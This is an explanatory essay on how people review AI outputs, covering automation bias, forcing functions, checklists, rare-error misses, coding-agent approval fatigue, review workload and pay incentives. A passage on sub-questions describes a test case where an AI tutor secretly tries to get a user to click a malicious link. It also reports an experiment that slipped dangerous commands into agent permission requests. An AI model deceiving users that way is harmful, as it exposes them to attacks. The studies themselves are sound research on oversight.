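An on-screen cue can mark which outputs deserve a closer look without requiring the reviewer to do anything. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tested two such cues on 72 physicians with AI training. Their first trial had shown how much wrong advice could harm trained physicians' diagnoses. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations whenever they wanted. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

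Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating for each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Under the trial's registered plan, red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that all three were completely confident. A general safety warning was to stay on the screen even with a green light.

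Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The registration required at least ten hours of earlier training with a language model, including practice in evaluating its output, so the cues seem to have added something that training had not. Unlike a course that teaches physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes, a red light draws attention to the specific case under review. The result doesn't show that cues would recover about half of the 14 points that physicians lost in the first trial, because the two trials had different participants and used different versions of ChatGPT.

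The physicians saw both cues or neither, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The 7.6-point gain also covers all six cases together, so some of it could have come from physicians trusting sound advice more readily when the light was green. That would be useful, but it is different from catching errors.

The lights may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, and other language models may spot planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves. One of the three models in the plan was GPT-5.1, which also produced the recommendations. If all three make the same mistake about a disease, the physician will see a green light next to wrong advice and might check it less than she would with no light.

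### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Software designers call a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer a "cognitive forcing function". *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reports the best-known experiment on such steps in AI-assisted decisions. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These steps reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

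The designs were less convenient, and participants tended to dislike and distrust the ones that helped them most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This is awkward for employers, because the people who benefit most may be those who were already the most willing to check.

The experiment predates the spread of chatbots and involved short choices with one right answer, so it offers only limited guidance on reviewing a ten-page draft. Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. In that experiment, three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

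In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review longer outputs. An AI system proposed a plan for a writing task and produced a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing the mental effort participants reported. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse.

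Participants themselves thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. This and the complaints in the 2021 experiment suggest that a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between required steps. Adding every step that sounds sensible is also a poor approach.

Judging first also takes time. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to do the task herself and would otherwise have spent five checking, the step removes much of the reason for using AI. An employer could limit the step to a random sample of outputs or to those with the highest stakes. When the two answers differ, the reviewer still has to decide which one is right. She could defer to the AI, or stick with her own wrong answer and make a false correction.

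Showing people more information is sometimes a better way to make them think than hiding it. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing them the whole solution reduced it more. A full solution gives a reviewer more to check against the evidence. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are consistent with this, since explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze.

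### Answering part of the question

A reviewer who can't redo a whole task may still be able to answer a small question within it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared asking people such smaller questions with showing them the AI's answers. The study used 122 difficult questions on which a language model, GPT-5-mini, had been least confident. They ranged from factual research to spotting deception by an AI assistant, and the participants were not experts in these subjects.

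One group answered the questions without help from the researchers. A second group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For a third group, the model split each question into smaller ones and gave the participants those where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined its own answers with theirs into a final answer.

| Condition | Right answers when the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Right answers when the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) |
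|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The model's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Sub-questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers helped a great deal when the model was right, but made no statistically significant difference when it was wrong. People adopted one of the model's suggestions in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. They report that the sub-question group showed no such pattern, which they attribute to people answering the sub-questions without seeing the model's answers.

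This finding is weaker than it sounds. Sub-questions avoided the lopsided pattern because they produced no significant gain in either column. Across all 122 questions, accuracy was 26.3% with sub-questions and 28.4% without assistance. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what participants saw. According to its analysis, they did not see the model's answers, but according to its description of the screen, each sub-question came with the AI's proposed answer and a confidence indicator. If the second account is right, hiding the answers can't explain the result.

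People also had little influence on many of the final answers. The model split a typical question into about nine parts and passed fewer than two of them to a person. For questions about long stories, it passed on almost none. Such answers are therefore a poor measure of how carefully the person checked.

For anyone designing a checklist, the results by question type are more useful than the averages. Sub-questions seemed to help with questions that combined several facts. On 20 of these, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with sub-questions and 45% without, a difference of only two questions. The sub-question method got all 17 questions about deception wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten sub-questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether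 the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer could have answered all ten correctly and still missed the deception.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgery has used required checks for much longer, and the same checklist has produced very different results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, asking about antibiotics and counting the instruments.

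In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist and 3,955 patients after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the improvement.

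Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found much smaller improvements in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist to a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths is consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth, but not with the halving in the earlier study.

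Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but in *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used it. The province had made the checklist compulsory and required hospitals to report compliance. This gave them a reason to tick the boxes, but not necessarily the time or help to change how their teams worked. If Leape is right, the study measured the effect of requiring the checklist rather than the effect of doing the checks.

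Anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying that people didn't follow the procedure properly, which is a weakness of the argument. But observers have seen teams skip checklist items. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist. The teams never completed every item in that part, and on average they carried out four of the 13.

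The difference may have other explanations. Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, so there was less to gain, and three months may have been too short for new habits to form. A randomised trial in Norway suggests that the list can work in a wealthy country. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Softeland and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments in random order and found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

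A reviewer of AI outputs usually works through a checklist alone. In an operating room, a nurse can hear that the surgeon has skipped the question about antibiotics, and the team can give a missed injection right away. When software shows the same kind of list to one person at a screen, no colleague is there to notice a false answer. An employer who wants to know whether the list works would have to watch some reviews, as Levy and colleagues did, because the completion records could show 100% whether or not it does.

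### Reasons for overriding medical alerts

Many hospital prescribing systems also require written reasons. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the software shows an alert, and the doctor must enter a reason to override it. As with the emissions tables, the extra work falls on the person who overrides the computer.

Reviewers are often right to disagree with a system's output. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors overrode about half of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. Anything that makes overriding harder therefore affects good decisions as well as bad ones.

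Brian Strom and colleagues published two randomised trials in 2010. In the first, some clinicians had to respond actively to an alert about combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with certain painkillers, while others received an ordinary alert. Requiring a response did not help, as clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the ordinary alerts.

The second trial tested an alert that almost completely blocked orders combining warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

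Written reasons have worked better when other people could see them. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in 47 practices. In some of them, doctors who prescribed antibiotics for infections that rarely need them had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record showed that they had given none. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in these practices and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. After adjustment, the requirement accounted for a drop of about seven percentage points.

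In that trial, the doctors had to do extra work to make a decision that was nearly always wrong, since it went against clear guidelines. Requiring a reviewer of AI outputs to justify each rejection would instead add work to the decision her employer needs her to make when an output is wrong. To catch more errors, it makes more sense to have her justify some of her acceptances in writing that a colleague will read, for example by naming the passage that supports the output. The requirement would probably have to be permanent. In the year after the antibiotic trial ended and the practices removed the prompt, inappropriate prescribing among the doctors who had used it rose from 6.1% to 10.2%.

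## Workload, rare errors and the reviewer's attention

Courses and checkboxes don't remove the limits that workload, drifting attention and rare errors place on a reviewer. Typing a reason or working through a checklist takes time, and her quota is rarely reduced to allow for it. She may know the AI system's weaknesses and take her attestation seriously but still have too little time for each output. Her attention may also drift during a long session, and she is more likely to overlook an error when errors are rare.

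### Four minutes per output

This example is invented, except for the search curve, which Lijo uses. A reviewer has eight hours to check 120 outputs, or four minutes each. The AI gets 5% of them wrong, and she needs an average of five minutes to find an error when there is one. On that curve, she catches 55% of the errors, and 2.2% of outputs go into use with an error.

Teaching her the true error rate can't improve these figures, because she already spends all her time checking. If each missed error lost her 600 minutes, Lijo's formula would give a checking time of about nine minutes per output, but checking all 120 would take almost 18 hours. She also gains nothing by hurrying through some outputs to spend longer on others, unless she can tell which are riskier. The table shows what would change the result.

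| Change | Checking time per output | Average time to find an error | Share of errors caught | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 min | 5 min | 55% | 2.2% |
| A one-minute form that reveals no errors | 3 min | 5 min | 45% | 2.7% |
| Half as many outputs | 8 min | 5 min | 80% | 1.0% |
| Better evidence beside each output | 4 min | 2 min | 86% | 0.7% |

If better evidence, such as the source passage next to every claim, cuts the average search from five minutes to two, fewer errors get past review than if the quota were halved. An employer would have to measure whether it saves that much time. A course could also shorten the search by teaching the reviewer where this particular system goes wrong.

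### More misses when errors are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. When half of the pictures contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

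People still missed fewer targets in total when targets were rare. When targets appeared in half the pictures, people missed 7% of them, so 3.5% of all pictures contained a missed target, compared with 0.3% when targets were rare. But targets had become 50 times rarer, while misses fell only about twelvefold. An organisation that buys a more accurate AI system may likewise benefit less than it expects.

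Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Since the cancers were the same, harder images can't explain the gap.

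A reviewer can also be good at finding common errors and bad at finding unusual ones in the same queue. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a lawyer who often catches invented cases might be much less likely to notice that a real case has since been overturned.

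The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped them find rare targets. This casts doubt on any workflow that locks the "approve" button for a few minutes, even though Lijo's curve predicts that longer searches catch more errors. The extra time may help little if people spend it waiting, or if they have become reluctant to call anything a target.

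The one remedy that worked was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to say a target was present. More recent experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also reduced the effect by adding trials with feedback, much as an employer might add seeded errors to a reviewer's work. Rewards can help too, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared influenced people's searches more than the reward for finding it.

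The 30% figure does not transfer directly to text or code. Reviewers can recognise a tool in a picture by sight, but they have to open the source to recognise a wrong number in a financial brief. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works. Many AI systems still make far more than one error per hundred outputs, so their errors are not yet as rare as Wolfe's targets. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, because people who keep finding nothing have less reason to keep looking.

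### Attention during a long session

People also tend to detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Text and code also stay on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can reread the paragraph if she notices the lapse.

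Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, reviewers miss rare errors partly because their attention fades, which can happen even when they know exactly how often the system fails.

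Some of the best data on long runs of approvals come from coding agents, AI programs that write code and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

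Most commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they want something different. Researchers can measure how well users check only if they know which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

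Fading attention could explain this pattern, but there are other explanations. Testers who had seen 50 harmless requests had good reason to expect another. Those who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, in which case the late group would have contained more careless people from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destroyed file would not have harmed them. Professionals protecting their own code might do much better than 13.6%.

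Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human approval looking poor. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. The experiment doesn't show how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked, which a fair comparison would need.

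### Recruiters who had a better AI

Reviewers may also check less because they correctly believe that the AI is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew who was good at maths.

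He randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect program, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with a program knew how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's advice, before the 32 that counted. They earned an average of $40.25 for the hour, plus up to $20 depending on their accuracy. They had to click on each part of an application to read it, which let him measure their effort.

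Recruiters with the 75% accurate program spent more time on the applications, copied the AI less automatically and judged applicants more accurately than those with the 85% accurate program. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. All the recruiters had been told their program's true accuracy and had practised with feedback, which is roughly what a good course would provide, but those with the more accurate program still made less effort.

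Dell'Acqua's model shows how this can happen without any mistaken beliefs. Suppose that checking always gives the right answer, but a recruiter would give up 20 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the effort. With the 75% program, checking is worth 80 to her and copying the program's answer is worth 75, so she checks everything and makes no mistakes. With the 85% program, copying is worth 85, so she copies every answer and gets 15% wrong, which leaves her employer worse off even though she is better off.

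The argument is much weaker if checking doesn't reliably lead to the right answer. A recruiter who is right only 80% of the time when she tries hard should copy the program that is right 85% of the time, and her employer should want her to. An employer considering a worse AI system to keep staff alert should therefore first compare the reviewers' accuracy with that of the better system working alone.

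An hour of recorded clicks and decisions can show that recruiters put in less effort, but it is poor evidence that they lost any skill. Popular accounts of the experiment go further. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment".

Lost effort did less harm in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where GPT-4o's more precise predictions helped people more than their reduced effort harmed them. The economists also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, it would still be best to give people some of the cases, but the combined accuracy would barely exceed that of the AI alone. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' behaviour and did not test people with the new model.

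### A company that doubled its code

Software companies can run into all these limits at once, because AI lets programmers write code faster than their colleagues can read it. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

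The company reached that point in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The total number of requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer.

The company coped partly by having people do more reviews, but mostly by shifting review to AI tools. The share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the pattern is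 what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time for detailed review.

Merge rates and revert rates (how often a later change undoes an earlier one) barely moved. A reviewer who approves everything unread produces a very high merge rate, so the merge rate can't show whether the missing human reviews were necessary. The revert rate is more useful, since a flood of obviously broken code should have forced developers to undo more of it. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

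A flat revert rate is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed yet, or that developers repair without undoing the original change. The rate is also a share of a growing total, and the number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times. Even if quality held up, the AI reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. Testing the human reviewers would require knowing how many faults were in the code they approved.

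He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The developers therefore do not seem to have become indifferent to AI-written code as such, and the volume of code seems to have weakened review more than misplaced trust in AI did.

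Other repositories give a mixed picture:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations. The median gap in human review between AI-assisted and other requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.
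- In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than human-written ones, though requests from all five merged faster.

These findings are compatible, because a project can discuss some AI-written changes at length and wave many others through.

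### What developers say about their reviews

Developers say they review AI-written code more strictly than code written by people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, with matching questions about the two kinds of code. Of those who answered both versions of a question on checking difficult logic, 50.9% said they scrutinised AI-written code more strictly. In the full survey, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% said they would block the change if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a person had.

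Such answers are weak evidence about behaviour. Responsible developers are expected to say they apply "stricter scrutiny", and only the AI version of the question offered that option. A developer answering honestly may also remember the few changes she examined closely and forget the dozens she approved in a hurry. Respondents reported using no more kinds of checks on AI-written code than on human-written code (an average of 2.90 versus 3.03). Rahman and colleagues say that the survey measures reported judgements, not review behaviour.

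In an experiment that observed decisions directly, Singh and others asked 385 developers whether to accept code changes labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Developers may sincerely hold the views they state about AI-written code but fail to act on them when the code is hard to follow.

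### Evidence that lets reviewers check less

If reviewers can't get more time, they can check fewer outputs, provided they have a way to know which ones to skip. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and checking whether accounts balance. He ran four AI models in three ways: with a plain request, with an instruction to cite a source passage and state a confidence level for each answer, and with a further step in which the model checked its own work.

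He then calculated how many answers a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors to 1%, choosing the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and testing it on the rest. With a plain request, a reviewer had to inspect every answer, because nothing distinguished the safer ones. Citations and confidence levels cut the share to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. The self-check cut it to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as a plain request and stayed within the limit in 16 of the 20 set-ups.

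The plain tool's 100% follows almost automatically from the method, since a tool that gives no confidence can't have a cut-off. The cut-off usually worked on new cases, which is more informative. But no human reviewers took part, and the calculation assumes they catch every error in the answers they inspect. Ahuja was the sole author, and most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones. About 7% of the quoted passages did not appear in the source, so the citations also need checking, although a program can detect these errors by searching the text.

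The models' stated confidence was also much less useful on some tasks. When they summarised real fund documents, it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a reviewer who relied on it to decide what to check would have skipped errors almost as often as correct answers.

The confidence display can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people did about as well when the AI gave one of three probabilities (low, medium or high) as when it gave its exact estimate. Whether the levels are accurate matters more than how many there are.

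Suppose the reviewer with 120 outputs skips the 60 that the tool is most confident about and spends eight minutes on each of the others, catching 80% of their errors. If the half she checks contains five of the day's six errors, the escaped-error rate falls to 1.7%, from 2.2% when she spends four minutes on every output. If the confidence levels are worthless and that half contains only three errors, the rate rises to 3.0%. For her to do better than by checking everything, the confidence levels must be accurate enough to put at least 69% of the errors in the half she checks.

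## Pay, liability and audits

More time and clearer evidence make careful checking possible, but they don't give a reviewer a reason to do it. If her employer judges her by how many outputs she closes each day, she may use any time she saves to close more. Training, attestations and required steps usually don't change how she is judged.

### When employers measure speed but not care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employers could pay them by results. Their answer is that most jobs involve several tasks, or one task with several sides to it, and some of these are much easier to measure than others. In their model, the employer can't see how a worker divides her attention, only imperfect measures (*x*) of what she produces, and pays

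wage = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …

where *β* is fixed pay and each *α* is the reward for one unit of a measure. The economists mainly study workers who care only about how much total effort they make. Raising the reward for one task then draws attention away from the others. If *x*₁ is volume and the employer has no measure of quality, a higher *α*₁ produces more volume and worse quality. The employer may do better to set *α*₁ to zero and pay a fixed wage, provided the worker will take reasonable care without extra pay for it.

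Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer needs an average of five minutes to find an error. On Lijo's search curve, if she spends eight minutes on each of 60 outputs in a day, she misses about 0.6 errors. If she spends two minutes on each of 240 outputs, she misses about eight. Her employer can see that she reviewed four times as many outputs, but not that she missed 13 times as many errors.

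Employers can count how often reviewers tick a compulsory checkbox, but that doesn't measure how carefully they check the AI output, so it can't be used to tie pay to the quality of review. If employers reward complete records, reviewers will complete them, but won't necessarily check the output more carefully.

The rise in silent approvals at the software company with a target for merged pull requests fits this prediction, but a shortage of reviewing time would also explain it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that productivity targets and lack of time together lead reviewers to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinising them. This is plausible, but the commentary doesn't test it.

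Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. An employer could judge the people who draft with AI on volume, and pay a separate group a fixed salary to check the drafts. The checkers would lose no pay by working slowly. But they would still need a reason to check carefully, so the employer would have to trust their goodwill or find a way to measure care.

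### Paying people to be right

Researchers can pay for accuracy because they know the right answers. In a maze experiment run before chatbots became widespread, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the pay was higher. Highlighting the AI's proposed path on the maze, which made mistakes easier to see, seems to have helped more. Its estimated effect was 2.47 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.93 for the higher pay. In a small follow-up, the AI's path turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this followed a wrong answer.

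A more realistic experiment gives less support to bonuses. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate by rating at least six sentences and getting 80% of them right. The researchers looked at the sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Without AI help, workers got 67.3% of these right with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bonus also did not significantly help workers who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, and they still did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong.

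The one sign of an effect was among workers without AI help, whose accuracy on sentences that the AI had misjudged was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of many comparisons. The 80% threshold may also have been a poor incentive. Someone who is right 68% of the time has about a 38% chance of reaching it over six ratings but a 14% chance over 25, so workers could improve their chances by doing fewer ratings.

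Other experiments with bonuses and prizes also had modest results. In two pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), participants who got a small bonus per correct answer had higher mean accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons. The prize for the top tenth in the emissions-table experiment did not improve accuracy. Many experiments offer no such reward. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on decisions made with AI and found that 41 mentioned base pay but no bonus. Participants in such studies may follow wrong advice partly because they earn nothing extra for catching it.

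### Paying people not to follow the AI

An employer could also pay reviewers for making their own judgement. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a person earns *γ* for a right answer, loses *β* for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost *λ* if she works out the answer herself. She accepts the AI's answer if

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(she is right) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

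Suppose she would be right 85% of the time and the AI 75%, she values her effort at 3 pence, and *γ* + *β* is 20 pence. The last term is 15 percentage points, so she follows any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, including this one. Doubling the stakes to 40 pence raises the cut-off to 77.5%, so she does the work herself. A bonus of about 3.5 pence for each right answer she works out alone would also remove the distortion.

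The researchers tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred images. Each participant saw the AI's label and its confidence, and then either accepted the label or moved to another screen to choose one. The three groups had different pay for right answers but the same maximum earnings.

| Pay for a right answer | Accepted the AI's label directly | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | Accuracy | Images finished |
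|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's label directly. But many people who said they would label an image themselves then chose the AI's label they had just seen. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did this to collect the bonus. If they had been reviewing AI outputs for an employer, the employer would have recorded many more independent checks than they had made.

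Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one reduced it, but their p-values overstate the evidence. The one-point gain from the targeted bonus is 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally give a *t*-value of about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. The paper reports 5.04, apparently because its weighting treats the sample as much larger than it was. People with the targeted bonus also finished fewer images, so they got about 15.4 right in five minutes, compared with 16.3 in the group without a bonus.

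### Having to explain one's work

A reviewer may also check more carefully if she expects to have to justify her decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission, but those accountable for other aspects of the task did not. This fits the multitask argument, because having to justify her speed gives a reviewer no additional reason to be careful.

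Other tests of accountability have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. One possible reason is that airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's questions add little. Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that there is little research on accountability among people who work with automation.

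An earlier report by the same group, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), found that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation verified it more. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. But the finding fits with an influential 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people think most carefully if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to well-informed people whose views they don't know and who care more about how they decided than about a particular outcome.

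An attestation meets few of these conditions. The reviewer usually sees it after she has made up her mind, she knows which answer the form requires, and nobody asks her a question. To meet more of them, an employer could tell her in advance that a knowledgeable colleague will pick a few of the outputs she reviews each week and ask what she checked and what she compared it with.

Holding reviewers accountable for their process is also fairer when errors are hard to find. If an employer judges only the outcome, a reviewer who checked thoroughly and missed one subtle error looks worse than one who approved everything unread and got lucky. But judging only the process can reward reviewers who merely appear careful, like the Berlin students who looked but missed what was there. An employer therefore also needs to know how many errors the reviewer catches.

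### A lawyer who filed false citations three times

Courts can impose far larger penalties than researchers can. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant gave him a list of the errors, and Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain why she should not sanction him. His reply included a quotation that does not appear in the decision he attributed it to. She warned him again and called him to a hearing. Two weeks before the hearing, he filed another brief that cited a non-existent case.

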